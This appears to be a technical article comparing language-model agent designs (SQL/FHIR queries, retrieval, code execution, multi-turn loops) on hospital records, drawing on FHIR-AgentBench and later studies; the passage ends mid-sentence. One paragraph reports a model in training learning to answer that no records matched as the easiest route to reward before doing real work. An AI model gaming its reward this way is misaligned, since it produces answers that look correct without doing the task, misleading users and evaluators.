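# Language-model agents on structured data: query generation, retrieval, code execution and multi-turn loops compared

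## Structured data, tools and the three measures

A language-model agent on structured data is software that uses a large language model, a program that takes in and produces text, to answer questions about a database or a set of coded records. A doctor might ask how often a patient received a certain drug, or a sales manager how many orders a customer has open. Engineers build such agents in several ways, and the choice affects which data the model works with and how often its final answer is right.

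### Tables and linked documents

Structured data is stored in named fields with defined types and links. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) contrasts two questions that an employee might ask a company's assistant. The software can answer "What is our company's return policy?" just by finding the right passage in a document. Answering "How many open orders does Acme Corp have?" requires picking out the right rows and counting them, because no document contains the answer.

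A hospital's prescriptions, in a database table, might look like this (the rows are invented):

| patient_id | stay_id | drug | ordered_on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 301 | famotidine | 2024-03-02 |
| 7 | 318 | famotidine | 2024-11-05 |
| 7 | 318 | lorazepam | 2024-11-05 |
| 7 | 318 | famotidine | 2024-11-09 |

Each column has a name and a type, and the stay_id column links every row to a second table of hospital stays and their admission dates. A data store's schema is the description of its tables, record types, fields and links. Both people and models need the schema before they can query the store.

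Health systems increasingly exchange records in another format. The standard one is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), published by the standards body HL7. Its basic building block is the resource, a small document of a fixed type, such as Patient, Encounter (a visit or hospital stay), Observation (a measurement) or MedicationRequest (a prescription). A patient's record is a set of resources linked by references, fields that hold the address of another resource.

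A FHIR prescription can identify its drug in either of two fields. As HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest* defines them, medicationCodeableConcept holds a code or name inside the prescription itself, while medicationReference holds a link to a separate Medication document. Here is the second row of the table above with the drug given as a link, cut down to the fields that matter:

```
{ "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
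  "id": "rx-2",
  "subject":    { "reference": "Patient/7" },
  "encounter":  { "reference": "Encounter/318" },
  "authoredOn": "2024-11-05",
  "medicationReference": { "reference": "Medication/m-52" } }

{ "resourceType": "Medication",
  "id": "m-52",
  "code": { "coding": [ { "code": "famotidine" } ] } }
```

The prescription does not contain the word "famotidine", so software must also fetch the linked record, Medication/m-52, to find the drug. HL7's *MedicationRequest Referenced Oral Axid Example*, a sample prescription for an ulcer drug, has the same kind of link but adds a readable label with the drug's name. The label is optional, so software cannot rely on it.

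HL7's *Medication List*, part of the American guide to FHIR, allows a hospital's server to record drugs in either way or in any mix of the two, and requires the software that reads the records to handle both. The separate document is typically for drugs that need more description than a standard code gives, such as a preparation a pharmacist mixes to order.

MIMIC-IV, a large database of de identified patient records from a single American academic medical center, is useful for comparisons because it exists both as tables and as FHIR documents. Bennett, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) describe the conversion in *MIMIC-IV on FHIR*. Their open sample of 100 patients became 915,281 documents and took up 7.5 times the storage of the original tables. In the full database, the median patient has 94 prescriptions and 2,935 charted observations.

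MIMIC's *Medication Background* lists a name and three different codes for drugs in the prescriptions table. The codes do not match one to one, so the converters created extra Medication documents to cover the combinations. The prescription format in MIMIC (2024) requires a patient and a date but makes the link to a hospital stay optional, so a count by stay will silently miss any prescription without that link.

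### Tokens, tools and turns

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. The prompt, which consists of the instructions, the question, the data and the results of earlier steps, has to fit inside this window.

Full patient records do not fit in a model's context window. Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025) found that one patient's record averaged about 3 million tokens in *FHIR-AgentBench*, a set of 2,931 test questions over the MIMIC sample. They limited every model to a 32,000-token window, so the average record was more than ninety times the limit, and it would have overflowed considerably larger windows too. Some part of the system therefore has to select which parts of the record to give the model.

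The model can only produce text, so it cannot do the selecting itself. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, describes how developers get around this by giving the model access to tools. A tool is a program the model can call: a database query, a record fetcher, or a code interpreter, which runs code the model has written and returns the output. The prompt describes each tool and how to call it. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and the parameters for this case. The software around the model, called the harness, then executes the call and can feed the result into the next prompt. The harness also runs the loop, offers the tools and sets limits, for example on how many calls the model may make.

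A turn is one model action and the tool result it returns. In a single-turn design, the model makes one fixed pass and cannot act further on what it retrieved. In a multi-turn loop, the model uses each tool result to choose its next action, until it answers or runs out of budget. The usual version is the reason-and-act loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Some writers reserve it for systems that plan or use tools, while Weber applies it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response. The broad sense is more convenient for comparing designs because it covers both a model that makes a single query and one that works through twenty steps.

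### One question, four designs

If the drug is famotidine, the answer to "How many times was this drug prescribed during the last hospital stay?" is 2 in the small table above. With FHIR documents like the pair above, a complete answer requires Encounters to identify the last stay, MedicationRequests, and the Medications they link to. Each MedicationRequest covers a single drug, so counting prescriptions means counting MedicationRequest documents.

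In query generation, the model translates the question into a formal query and the data store executes it. In SQL, the standard query language for tables, it could write:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM prescriptions
WHERE patient_id = 7 AND drug = 'famotidine'
  AND stay_id = (SELECT stay_id FROM stays
                 WHERE patient_id = 7
                 ORDER BY admitted_on DESC LIMIT 1);
```

The database finds the last stay, counts the matching rows and returns a number. A query in FHIR's own search language returns the matching documents, sometimes with a total, but the client has to do most further calculation.

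In retrieval-augmented prompting, a tool fetches the patient's prescriptions and the harness places them in the prompt. The model reads through them and counts.

With retrieval and a code interpreter, the tool fetches the same prescriptions, but the model writes a short program to filter and count them, then reports the program's output.

In a multi-turn loop, the model can fetch the stays first, see which is the latest, and then ask for the prescriptions. If the prescriptions contain links instead of drug names, it can fetch the Medication documents before it answers.

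The designs differ in how many turns the agent has and in whether the model does the computing itself, by reading and counting, or hands it to a program. People often conflate these two differences.

| | The model computes | A program computes |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed pass | Fetch records once; the model reads and counts | Fetch records once and run code on them, or send one SQL query that counts |
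| Multi-turn loop | Fetch records as often as needed; the model reads and counts | Fetch records as often as needed and run code on them |

An SQL query belongs in the right-hand column, even though it isn't a code interpreter, because the database does the arithmetic. The model acts only as a "translator and summarizer", as Ahmed puts it.

Multi-turn loops and code execution are easy to confuse because commercial products tend to bundle them. Weber found that the coding agents of four major providers all run on a reason-and-act loop, and these agents also execute code. A team that replaces a plain prompt with one of them and gets better answers cannot tell whether the loop or the code helped. The two are likely to help with different problems. Extra turns can bring in a document that the first fetch missed, but they do not by themselves stop a model from losing count in a list of 94 prescriptions.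 A program will not lose count, but it counts only what the agent fetched, and only by the rule that the model wrote into it. Lee and colleagues compared five designs on the same patient records and varied turns and code separately.

### Precision, recall and answer correctness

To see where a design fails, we have to score its record retrieval and its answers separately. For a given question, let R be the set of records needed to answer it and S the set of records the agent retrieved. Vertical bars denote the number of records in a set, and R ∩ S is the set of records in both R and S.

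precision = |R ∩ S| / |S|

recall = |R ∩ S| / |R|

answer correctness = 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, otherwise 0

Precision is the share of the retrieved records that were needed, and recall is the share of the needed records that the agent retrieved. Lee and colleagues average each measure over their questions, so answer correctness is the share of questions whose final answer matches the reference. The agents reply in free text, so a second language model judges whether each answer matches.

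Measuring recall requires knowing which records a question needs, and few benchmarks include that information. Lee and colleagues started from questions that had a correct SQL query. They changed each query to return every row the answer was based on, not just the answer, and traced those rows to the corresponding FHIR documents.

Suppose the patient's last stay included 4 prescriptions of famotidine, and those are the only records needed. The agent retrieves 8 prescriptions, including 3 of those 4. Precision is 3/8, or 0.375, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The agent correctly counts the 3 needed records it retrieved and answers 3, so answer correctness is 0. For a counting question, one missing record is enough to make the answer wrong, even when recall is 0.75.

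The agent could instead have fetched all 94 of the patient's prescriptions. Recall would then rise to 1, and precision would drop to 4/94, or about 0.04. Whether this is better depends on the next step, in which either the model or a program has to find the 4 relevant records among the 94.

The fractions need special rules when a set is empty, which happens often. When Lee and colleagues ran the queries, about 24% of the questions had an empty answer, and they deliberately kept these questions. If a question needs no records and the agent retrieves some anyway, precision is 0 and the question is left out of the recall average. If it needs records and the agent retrieves none, recall is 0 and the question is left out of the precision average. If both sets are empty, both measures are 1. The two averages therefore do not cover exactly the same questions, and retrieving nothing when records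 are needed lowers only the agent's recall.

Good retrieval does not guarantee a correct answer. In one error that Lee and colleagues describe, the agent was asked this same question about famotidine. It fetched the patient's 4 Encounters and 77 MedicationRequests and wrote code to count the famotidine prescriptions from the last visit. The code looked for the drug's name in each prescription's medicationCodeableConcept, but all 77 prescriptions linked to a separate document instead. The code therefore found no matches, and the agent answered 0 when the correct answer was 1.

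The same pattern appears across the questions that depend on the Patient document. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the single-turn design that fetched records and had the model read them scored 1.00 on recall, 0.01 on precision and 0.00 on answer correctness. A precision of 0.01 is consistent with the agent retrieving the Patient documents of all 100 people in the sample to find the one it needed, though Lee and colleagues do not say this explicitly.

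An agent can also answer correctly without retrieving any of the relevant records, for example by answering "yes" when asked whether a patient ever received a drug. On medication questions, the same single-turn design had a recall of 0.00 but still answered 5% correctly, which Lee and colleagues attribute to chance, especially on yes-or-no questions. However, its average precision was 0.16, which is inconsistent with zero recall. Under the formulas above, an agent that has any precision on a question that needs records must also have some recall. Perhaps the breakdown credited recall only when the agent retrieved every needed document, so a prescription retrieved without its Medication document would score zero. If so, some of the correct answers may not have been due to chance alone.

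## Five designs tested on the same patient records

In 2025 Lee and colleagues ran the most complete controlled comparison of these designs. They built five agents and tested each with four language models on the same 2,931 questions about the same patients. Newer models have since surpassed all four, so the scores are out of date. The differences between designs are more useful, because the models, questions and records were the same for every design.

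### The questions and the records

The questions came from EHRSQL-2024, which pairs questions from hospital staff with SQL queries that answer them. Lee and colleagues kept only the questions about a single patient, such as how many hemoglobin tests someone has had since a given month. Questions about many patients would have needed so many requests to the server that most of the test would have been spent waiting. They also dropped questions that depend on data missing from the FHIR version of the records.

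EHRSQL-2024 uses a tidied copy of MIMIC, with all text in lower case and all dates moved to a fixed year. Lee's team reversed these changes, so the agents had to handle inconsistent spelling. For example, a drug written as "lorazepam" in EHRSQL can appear in the original records as "Lorazepam" or "LORazepam". When a question used a relative date such as "today", the team told the agent what date to assume. They also added hints where the SQL relied on a convention that an outsider could not guess, such as "SpO2" meaning the field named "oxygen saturation pulse oximetry".

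Verily's *Introducing FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), a post by the health company that helped build the benchmark, reports 80 question templates. Each template therefore appears about 37 times on average, with different patients, drugs and dates. An agent that mishandles one template will tend to get dozens of questions wrong, so the 2,931 questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

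The average patient has about 9,000 resources, and the average question needs 14.5 of them. But about 80% of the questions need two or fewer, while the other 20% need around 70 each, with a maximum of 2,257. The number can't be predicted from a question's wording, since the same question can need one resource for one patient and hundreds for another.

At 3 million tokens per patient, an average resource takes up about 330 tokens. The 32,000-token window that Lee and colleagues set for every model therefore holds fewer than 100 average resources, and the instructions and question reduce that number further. The four models were OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two models with downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. In a preliminary test, putting the whole record in the prompt failed consistently.

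### What each agent could do

The agents drew on three tools. With the query generator, the model writes a search in FHIR's own language, for example:

```
Observation?patient=7&code=220210&date=ge2133-12-31
```

This query requests patient 7's observations with the code 220210, dated December 31, 2133 or later (MIMIC shifts its dates into the future to protect patients' privacy). The model can filter as precisely as needed, but only by using the server's codes.

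The retriever is simpler. The model specifies a patient and a resource type, and the retriever returns every resource of that type for that patient. It can also fetch a single resource by ID, but it cannot filter by date, code or hospital stay.

The code interpreter runs Python. The harness loads the retrieved resources into a variable that the program can use, so the model does not have to copy them out.

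| Design | How it gets records | Who computes the answer | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query generator | One FHIR search | The model, by reading | One pass |
| Single-turn retriever | One request for a resource type | The model, by reading | One pass |
| Single-turn retriever with code | One request for a resource type | A program | One pass |
| Multi-turn retriever | Repeated requests | The model, by reading | Loop |
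| Multi-turn retriever with code | Repeated requests | Programs, with the option of rerunning them | Loop |

Lee and colleagues describe the single pass as one retrieval call for one resource type, which is a severe restriction. For example, an agent needs both Encounters and Procedures to find out whether a patient had a certain procedure during their first hospital visit. A single-turn agent can fetch only one of these and has to guess the rest.

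All five prompts list the available resource types, give worked examples and tell the model to say so if it cannot find the information. Only the single-turn prompts also tell the model not to plan ahead, so the single-turn and loop designs differ in an instruction as well as in the number of turns. This instruction probably has a much smaller effect than being able to fetch more records.

### Code and turns as a two-by-two experiment

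With o4-mini, the five designs scored as follows:

| Design | Answer correctness | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query generator | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Single-turn retriever | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Single-turn retriever with code | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Multi-turn retriever | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Multi-turn retriever with code | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

The four retriever designs make up a two-by-two experiment. Two have code and two do not, and in each pair one agent works in a single turn and the other in a loop. Here are their correctness scores again, in that layout:

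| | Without code | With code | Change from adding code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 0.22 | 0.33 | +11 points |
| Loop | 0.20 | 0.50 | +30 points |
| Change from adding the loop | −2 points | +17 points | |

If code and the loop had independent effects, adding 11 points for code and subtracting 2 for the loop would take the baseline from 0.22 to about 0.31. The agent with both scored 0.50, 19 points higher. A team that started from the plain single-turn agent and tested each change separately would have concluded that code helps somewhat and a loop doesn't help.

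The multi-turn loop without code has the highest recall of the five designs, at 0.71, but the lowest correctness. The extra turns retrieved more of the needed records, which the model still could not turn into correct answers. Chance could explain the 2-point fall in correctness, but the gap between recall and correctness is far too large for that.

### The same sums for the other three models

Lee and colleagues give the corresponding scores for the other models in an appendix. This table shows the changes in correctness, in percentage points. The last column shows how much the combined effect of code and a loop exceeded the sum of their separate effects.

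| Model | Code, in one turn | Code, in a loop | Loop, without code | Loop, with code | Extra from combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +11 | +30 | −2 | +17 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +18 | +24 | −1 | +5 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +10 | +27 | −3 | +14 | 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +19 | +30 | −1 | +10 | 11 |

Code execution raised correctness in all eight comparisons. Adding a multi-turn loop raised correctness for every model with code execution and lowered it slightly for every model without it. The extra gain from combining the two varied a lot, and was largest for o4-mini and only about a third as large for Gemini. The paper's main results show all five designs only for o4-mini, so anyone who reads just that table will expect too much from the combination.

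The loop's effect on recall is less consistent. Without code, the loop raised recall by 13 points for o4-mini, 11 for Gemini and 15 for Qwen, but by 2 for Llama, from 0.78 to 0.80. With code, the gains for the same models, in that order, were 10, 2, 15 and 2 points. Llama had little to gain because its recall in a single turn was already as high as most models reached in a loop. Its precision was also about the same in both, at 0.34 and 0.33, which suggests that it fetched much the same records either way. That is hard to reconcile with a limit of one resource type per pass, so Llama may have made several requests in its single turn.

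With code execution, the multi-turn loop raised Llama's correctness from 0.36 to 0.46, but recall barely changed, so better retrieval can't account for much of the gain. The gain more likely came from what the agent did with the records it retrieved, such as running a second program after seeing the output of the first.

The query generator had the highest precision of the five designs for every model, between 0.46 and 0.58, and the lowest recall, between 0.40 and 0.44. It scored 3 to 11 points higher on correctness than the single-turn retriever without code and 3 to 9 points lower than the single-turn retriever with code.

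Verily concludes from these results that the architecture matters more than the model. That is true of these four models, which were fairly similar in ability. Their scores within any one design differ by at most 7 points, while the best and worst designs differ by 24 to 30 points for any one model. Over a wider range of models, the choice of model matters a great deal too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran untrained Qwen3 models of four sizes in a loop with code, on a subset of the same questions. Correctness rose from 11% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest.

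### Results by type of record

Lee and colleagues also break down the o4-mini results by the type of resource each question needs. The table gives answer correctness. The numbers of questions are inferred from the published rates. They are the group sizes at which those rates give whole numbers of correct answers that add up to the overall scores.

| Resource needed | Questions | Query generator | One turn | One turn, code | Loop | Loop, code |
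|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 1,146 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| None ("Empty") | 701 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Medication or MedicationRequest | 498 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Encounter | 392 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Procedure | 108 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Patient | 44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Condition | 35 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
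| Location | 7 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Adding code did not always help. On Encounter questions, it cut single-turn correctness from 0.88 to 0.55, or from 345 correct answers to 215. Retrieval does not explain the drop, because the agent had nearly all the relevant records in both designs, with recall of at least 0.99.

A likely reason is that most patients have few Encounters. The model can read a short list and notice that an entry is an outpatient appointment. A program applies whatever rule the model wrote, and in one error that Lee and colleagues describe, it counted an outpatient visit as a hospital stay. Code lowered correctness on these questions by less in the loop, from 0.89 to 0.79. It also lowered correctness on procedure questions, by 13 points in one turn and 11 in a loop.

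The pattern was reversed for observation questions, which cover lab results, vital signs and fluid measurements and make up 39% of the benchmark. Without code, o4-mini got almost none of them right, even in the loop, where its recall was 0.61. With code, it got 20% right in one turn and 37% in a loop. A patient can easily have thousands of observations, far more than fit in the context window, so a model that has to read them all is unlikely to answer correctly.

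The multi-turn loop improved results most on the smaller question groups. Without code execution, it raised recall on Condition questions from 0.40 to 1.00 and correctness from 0.43 to 0.97. Correctness on Procedure questions rose from 0.66 to 0.92, and the agent answered all seven Location questions correctly after getting them all wrong without the loop. Once it had fetched the records for these groups, the agent could apparently answer most questions by reading them, without running code.

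Every design did poorly on medication questions. Even the loop with code answered only 14% of them correctly, with a recall of 0.20. As with the famotidine question, the agent has to fetch the prescriptions and then the separate documents that name the drugs. A single-turn agent cannot do both, and the looping agents could but usually failed.

The weaker designs succeeded mostly on two kinds of question. Encounter questions and questions with no matching records make up 37% of the benchmark, but they accounted for 79% of the correct answers from the single-turn retriever without code and 82% of those from the query generator.

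### Questions with no matching records

About 24% of the questions have no matching records. For example, a question may ask when a patient last received a drug they never received. The right answer to these questions is "never", "no" or zero, and the rule for scoring them has a large effect on the averages.

Under the stated rule, an agent gets a precision of 1 on such a question only if it retrieves nothing. The "Empty" rows of the breakdown do not fit this rule. They show a precision of 1.00 for all five designs, which would mean that no agent retrieved any records for any of the 701 questions.

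That is very hard to believe, because the tool returns all of a patient's records of a given type. An agent checking whether a patient ever received a drug will normally fetch the prescriptions, and most patients have dozens. The scoring software probably gave these questions a 1 regardless of what the agent fetched.

The overall recall scores support this reading. They match the breakdown almost exactly in four of the five designs if all 701 questions count as 1. Without those questions, recall is considerably lower:

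| Design, with o4-mini | Published recall | Recall on questions that need records |
|---|---|---|
| Query generator | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Single-turn retriever | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Single-turn retriever with code | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Multi-turn retriever | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Without code, the correction widens the loop's advantage in recall from 13 points to 17. A corrected recall figure for the loop with code would be unreliable, because the rows of the breakdown imply an overall recall of 0.72 while the published total is 0.68. Precision falls even more than recall, from the published 0.33 to roughly 0.12 for the multi-turn retriever without code.

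The breakdown also suggests that the software scored recall as all or nothing. In the four designs whose totals add up, every recall rate corresponds to a whole number of questions, as all-or-nothing scoring would produce. On Observation questions, for instance, the single-turn retriever's recall of 0.4110 is 471 out of 1,146. The published recall is therefore best read as the share of questions for which the agent had all the needed records.

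The questions with no matching records also affect the two-by-two reading of correctness. Here is o4-mini's correctness with the two kinds of question separated:

| | One turn | One turn, code | Loop | Loop, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need records (2,230) | 21.5% | 26.4% | 23.4% | 42.8% |
| Questions with no matching records (701) | 22.7% | 55.5% | 9.3% | 73.7% |

On the questions that need records, code adds only about 5 points in a single turn, down from 11. Of the 339 extra correct answers that code produced in one turn, 230 were to questions with no matching records. In the loop, code adds about 19 points. The loop now adds 2 points even without code, and about 16 with it. The extra gain from combining the two falls from 19 points to between 14 and 15, which is still large.

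The apparent harm from a loop without code came from the questions with no matching records, where the loop gave 94 fewer correct answers than the single pass. It gave 43 more correct answers than the single pass on the other questions.

An agent can correctly report that something is absent from a record even when its search was faulty. In the famotidine error, the program answered 0 because it looked in the wrong field. If the patient had never received famotidine, the same program would have earned full marks. Some of the 230 extra answers may be of this kind, but the totals don't show how many.

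*PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found direct signs of this problem. Agents judged claims about simulated patients, such as whether someone had received a vaccine during their latest completed visit, and could give "insufficient evidence" as a verdict. One experiment added a note explaining how FHIR marks a completed visit. With the note, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found the right visit in all 900 cases where the evidence was insufficient, up from 661 without it, but its share of correct verdicts in those cases fell from 49% to 29%.

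Of the 226 verdicts that went from right to wrong, 170 were in cases where the agent had newly found the visit. Before the note, it had apparently reported insufficient evidence because it couldn't find the visit, and this happened to be the right answer. This is only an association, which Cuturrufo and colleagues found by going back over the logs, but it is strong enough to cast doubt on high scores on empty questions when an agent's retrieval is poor.

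A model can also exploit this weakness during training. Knorr and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding correct answers on this benchmark, where 110 of their 424 validation questions had no matching records. The model first learned to answer that no records matched, the easiest way to earn a reward, and only later improved on questions that required it to work with the data. Benchmarks that mix the two kinds of question should report a separate score for each.

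### Combinations the experiment left out

Lee and colleagues tested the query generator only in a single turn without code. They left out three combinations: the query generator with code, in a loop, and in a loop with code. Its low score therefore reflects one search followed by reading, and is weak evidence of how well searches work in general.

The omission matters because a loop could plausibly repair the query generator's typical mistake. In one published error, the agent searched for breathing rates under a standard international code, but the hospital had stored them under its own code, 220210. The search returned nothing, and the agent reported that there was no such measurement. In a loop, it could have looked at a few observations, found the local code and searched again, though it is unknown whether o4-mini would have done so.

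The retriever has a different limitation. Because it returns whole resource types, the agent has almost no control over precision. Suppose a patient has 500 observations and the question needs one of them. The best possible request for that type has a precision of 1/500, or 0.002, and the agent cannot narrow it further. Fetching a second type to improve recall usually lowers precision again. (The agent can fetch single resources by ID, but first it has to learn the IDs, usually from records that it has already fetched.)

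The low precision thus comes mostly from the retriever itself, and a better model could not have raised it much. This also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about reading versus code. The agents without code had to read whatever the retriever returned, in a context window that holds fewer than 100 average records. Code looks best when the alternative is reading a lot of irrelevant material. Lee and colleagues found that agents with all the needed records gave better answers when precision was higher. A retriever with filters, which they suggest building, might have narrowed the gap between the agents with and without code.

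### Later comparisons

Later studies repeat parts of this experiment. Knorr and colleagues rebuilt the best design, a loop with code, in their own harness, and o4-mini answered 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% in the original. The scores are close even though the second study used a subset of the questions and a different automatic grader. Knorr and colleagues did not rerun the other four designs, so their work supports the best score but does not test the differences between designs. Systems trained or tuned for the benchmark have since scored well above both the original and the repeat.

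*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) separates working over several turns from choosing which records to fetch, which the 2025 loop combined. It tested three models, OpenAI's GPT 5.3, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Scout, on the charts of 100 simulated patients. In the first condition, a model received the relevant chart and answered in one turn. In the second, it had the same information but worked in a loop, with 13 tools and up to 40 actions. In the third, it worked in the same loop but started with only the patient's identifier and had to find the evidence itself.

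Moving from a single turn to a loop, with the same information, lowered the score in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. For example, GPT 5.3's score for summarizing a chart fell from 0.34 to 0.20. Some of the decline came from sessions that scored zero because they returned no usable answer within their budget. A loop without code also slightly lowered the scores of the 2025 agents.

When the task was to list a patient's diagnoses, however, agents that found their own evidence beat the single-turn setup with all three models, and GPT 5.3's score rose from 0.71 to 0.84. *Synthetic Hospital* attributes this to the need to assemble evidence from many visits. None of its three conditions varied the use of code, so it cannot show whether a loop and code still help more together than separately. Its tasks also require more medical judgment than counting prescriptions does.

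In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) compared whole harnesses instead of designs. They ran five models with downloadable weights in five harnesses, including the commercial coding agents Codex and Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks, and repeated each combination for a total of three runs. The harness and how well it suited the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. No harness was best for every model and task.

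One of the wider gaps was on questions about long patient histories, where Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.49 in a harness called ZeroClaw and 0.77 in Codex. Both harnesses run a model in a loop with tools, so the two agents would fall in the same cell of the two-by-two table. Their 28-point gap is larger than the 17 points o4-mini gained from a loop with code in 2025, though the figures are not directly comparable because the tasks and models differ. Still, the 2025 scores come from one implementation of each design, and a better or worse implementation could have changed any of them considerably.

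## Turning the question into one query

A model that only translates the question into a formal query does not need to read the records, so its prompt stays about the same size whether the data store holds a hundred rows or a hundred million.

### From question to query

Most research on this design uses SQL and is called text-to-SQL. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt. It starts with the commands that would create each table, which list the columns and their types, followed by a line of background knowledge and then the question. The prompt ends with the word SELECT, and the model continues from there.

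The database parses the finished query and checks that every table and column in it exists. It then filters the rows, joins tables on the columns that link them, and counts, sorts or averages what is left. These steps are exact, so any mistake in the result comes from the query or the data.

Besides its search language, FHIR has a second language, FHIRPath, which can do more. A FHIRPath expression follows a path through the fields of a patient's record, and it can filter, count and follow links along the way. This one counts the patient's famotidine prescriptions:

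```
Bundle.entry.resource.where(
    resourceType = 'MedicationRequest' and
    medicationReference.resolve().code.coding
        .where(code = 'famotidine').exists()
).count()
```

"Bundle" is a single file containing the patient's record, and resolve() follows the link from the prescription to the Medication document. A single query can therefore include this step, which the looping agents of 2025 usually missed.

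### What the model has to know beforehand

To write that expression, the model needs three facts: prescriptions are MedicationRequests, the drug's name is in a linked document, and this hospital spells it "famotidine". A schema covers the first two but usually omits stored values like "famotidine", and it rarely defines an organization's own terms.

The best-known text-to-SQL benchmark, BIRD, supplies some of this knowledge as a hint with each question. The BIRD paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, gives the example of a bank that grants loans only to account owners. The query needs the condition account.type = 'OWNER', which a model could not infer from the question alone. In 2024 an IBM system scored about 68% with the hints and 57% without them.

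Some gaps in a model's knowledge cause errors that are easy to notice. *Dial* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had to list the ten best-paid employees in an Oracle database. It ended its query with LIMIT 10, which works in MySQL but not in Oracle, so the database rejected it with an error code. A harness can catch such an error and prompt the model to fix the query.

Filtering on a wrong value causes no error, because an empty result is the correct output when no records meet the condition. The result is empty both when the hospital never uses the code in the query and when the patient never had the test. If the query also counts the records, it returns 0, which looks like a real answer.

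When a query uses a wrong field name, the outcome depends on the query language. An SQL database rejects a column name that doesn't exist. FHIRPath is more permissive, because most FHIR fields are optional and a missing one is normal. *FHIRPath-QA* (Frew, Bheda and Tripp, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to name the last care unit a patient stayed in. The model filtered the Location documents by date, but Locations have no dates; those are in the Encounters that link to them. The query returned an empty list instead of the cardiac intensive care unit.

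### The respiratory-rate error

A clear case of a wrong value is the breathing-rate search that Lee and colleagues published, in which the agent used an international code and the hospital its own. The question was when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 "today", which the benchmark set as December 31, 2133. The agent's search began as follows, and two further conditions limited it to that day:

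```
Observation?patient=XXX&code=9279-1
```

The query has the right resource type, patient and dates, but it searches for 9279-1, the code for respiratory rate in LOINC, an international catalogue of medical measurements. The server stored the reading, 21 breaths per minute at 2 a.m., under the local code 220210, so the search missed it.

FHIR standardizes the fields of a record, but a hospital can still put its own codes in them. A search that fails at one hospital might therefore work at another, and the model may be unable to determine from the question or the FHIR standard which code a hospital uses.

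Such misses seem to have been common on observation questions. With o4-mini, the query generator had a recall of 0.09 on these, compared with 0.41 for the single-turn retriever. Lee and colleagues blame the query generator's errors on overly specific queries. Each condition added to remove irrelevant records can also exclude the right one.

Automatic checks can find some of these silent errors. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) tested two in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*. One translates the query back into English and compares it with the question, and the other runs the query on small made-up datasets. These methods flagged 64% of a strong text-to-SQL system's errors. The respiratory-rate search would probably pass the first check, since "respiratory rate" is a correct translation of 9279-1. To catch that error, the software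 would have to check which codes the hospital uses.

### Queries against retrieval on the same patients

Frew and colleagues compared query generation with retrieval on the 100 patients of the MIMIC sample. They started with 61 question templates, each answerable with a single FHIRPath expression, and had a model reword them in the style of clinicians and of patients. This produced 2,095 questions with reference queries and answers. The main test set used 273 of these, 181 in clinicians' wording and 92 in patients'.

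They also built the questions around events in each patient's record, so an agent should rarely get credit by luck for returning an empty result, which was a problem with the 2025 benchmark.

In the query-first design, the model writes one FHIRPath expression, and software runs it on the patient's full record. The retrieval-first design follows the single-turn retriever of Lee and colleagues. An attempt failed if the query had invalid syntax or if the fetched records did not fit in the model's context window.

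With o4-mini, the retrieval-first design used an average of about 630,000 tokens per question, 391 times as many as the query-first design, which used about 1,600. Its token use also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 1.9 million tokens, compared with 420 for query-first.

However, the 391-fold figure overstates what a working system would save. Frew and colleagues counted the tokens they tried to send even when the records were too long for the model, so patients with huge records raise the average even though the model never processed their prompts. The saving on questions whose records fit within the model's limit must be smaller, though probably still large.

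Accuracy was much closer. The table gives the results for clinicians' wording, with patients' wording in brackets.

| Model and design | Accuracy, failures counted as wrong | Failure rate | Accuracy without failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, retrieval | 0.33 (0.33) | 0.36 (0.34) | 0.51 (0.49) |
| o4-mini, query | 0.35 (0.38) | 0.09 (0.15) | 0.39 (0.45) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, retrieval | 0.42 (0.41) | 0.17 (0.14) | 0.50 (0.48) |
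| GPT-4.1-mini, query | 0.25 (0.27) | 0.15 (0.23) | 0.29 (0.35) |
| GPT-4o-mini, retrieval | 0.24 (0.15) | 0.46 (0.40) | 0.45 (0.25) |
| GPT-4o-mini, query | 0.25 (0.28) | 0.02 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.31) |

If failures count as wrong answers, query-first wins four of the six comparisons. If they are left out, retrieval-first wins five of six. The columns are related by a simple formula:

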